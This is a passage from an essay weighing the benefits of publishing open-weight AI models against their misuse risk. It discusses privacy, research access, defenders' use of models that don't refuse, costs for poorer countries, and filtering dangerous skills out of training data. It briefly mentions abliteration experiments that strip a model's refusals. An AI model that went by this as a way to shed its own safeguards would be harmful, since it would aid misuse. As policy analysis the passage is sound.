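Marginal risk covers only the harm, so a decision about whether to publish a model also has to consider what people would lose without it. Users would lose privacy and the freedom to adapt the model, and outside researchers would lose the chance to study it. UK AISI, which considers the misuse risk serious, adds that organisations can rely on a downloaded model not to change or disappear. It also uses open weights for some of its own safety research. Most of the experiments on abliteration and data filtering would have been impossible without access to weights.

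Models that don't refuse also help defenders, as one helped Hugging Face's investigators. Penetration testers can use the same programs as attackers, including ARTEX. The security company Censys found 1,465 computers running ARTEX with its control page exposed to the internet, and 155 of them also ran another tool common in attacks. Some of the others may belong to legitimate testers, but the lack of another attack tool doesn't prove that.

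Low cost matters particularly in poorer countries. Hackers have broken into at least 15 healthcare institutions in Argentina, and Kaspersky has described an AI-assisted campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. Few such organisations can afford a large security team. In UK AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per cyber task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, counting only tasks that both models reliably solved. Closed models can be cheap too, but local companies can offer an open-weight model themselves, and it stays usable if the original provider raises its price or leaves the country.

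These benefits don't all require a model with every dangerous skill. A hospital can summarise patient records in private with a model that lacks detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous. A researcher can study how refusals work in such a model, and a company can adapt it to a minority language. Developers could therefore filter dangerous biology out of the training data and keep most of the benefits, though some biologists would need another source of help.

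The reply is weaker for hacking, because defenders need many of the skills that attackers use. Giving vetted security teams access before the weights are public, as Z.ai planned with GLM-5.3, would preserve more of the defensive benefit than removing those skills from the model. But someone would have to decide which teams qualify, and a small hospital in Argentina might have more trouble getting access than a large American bank.
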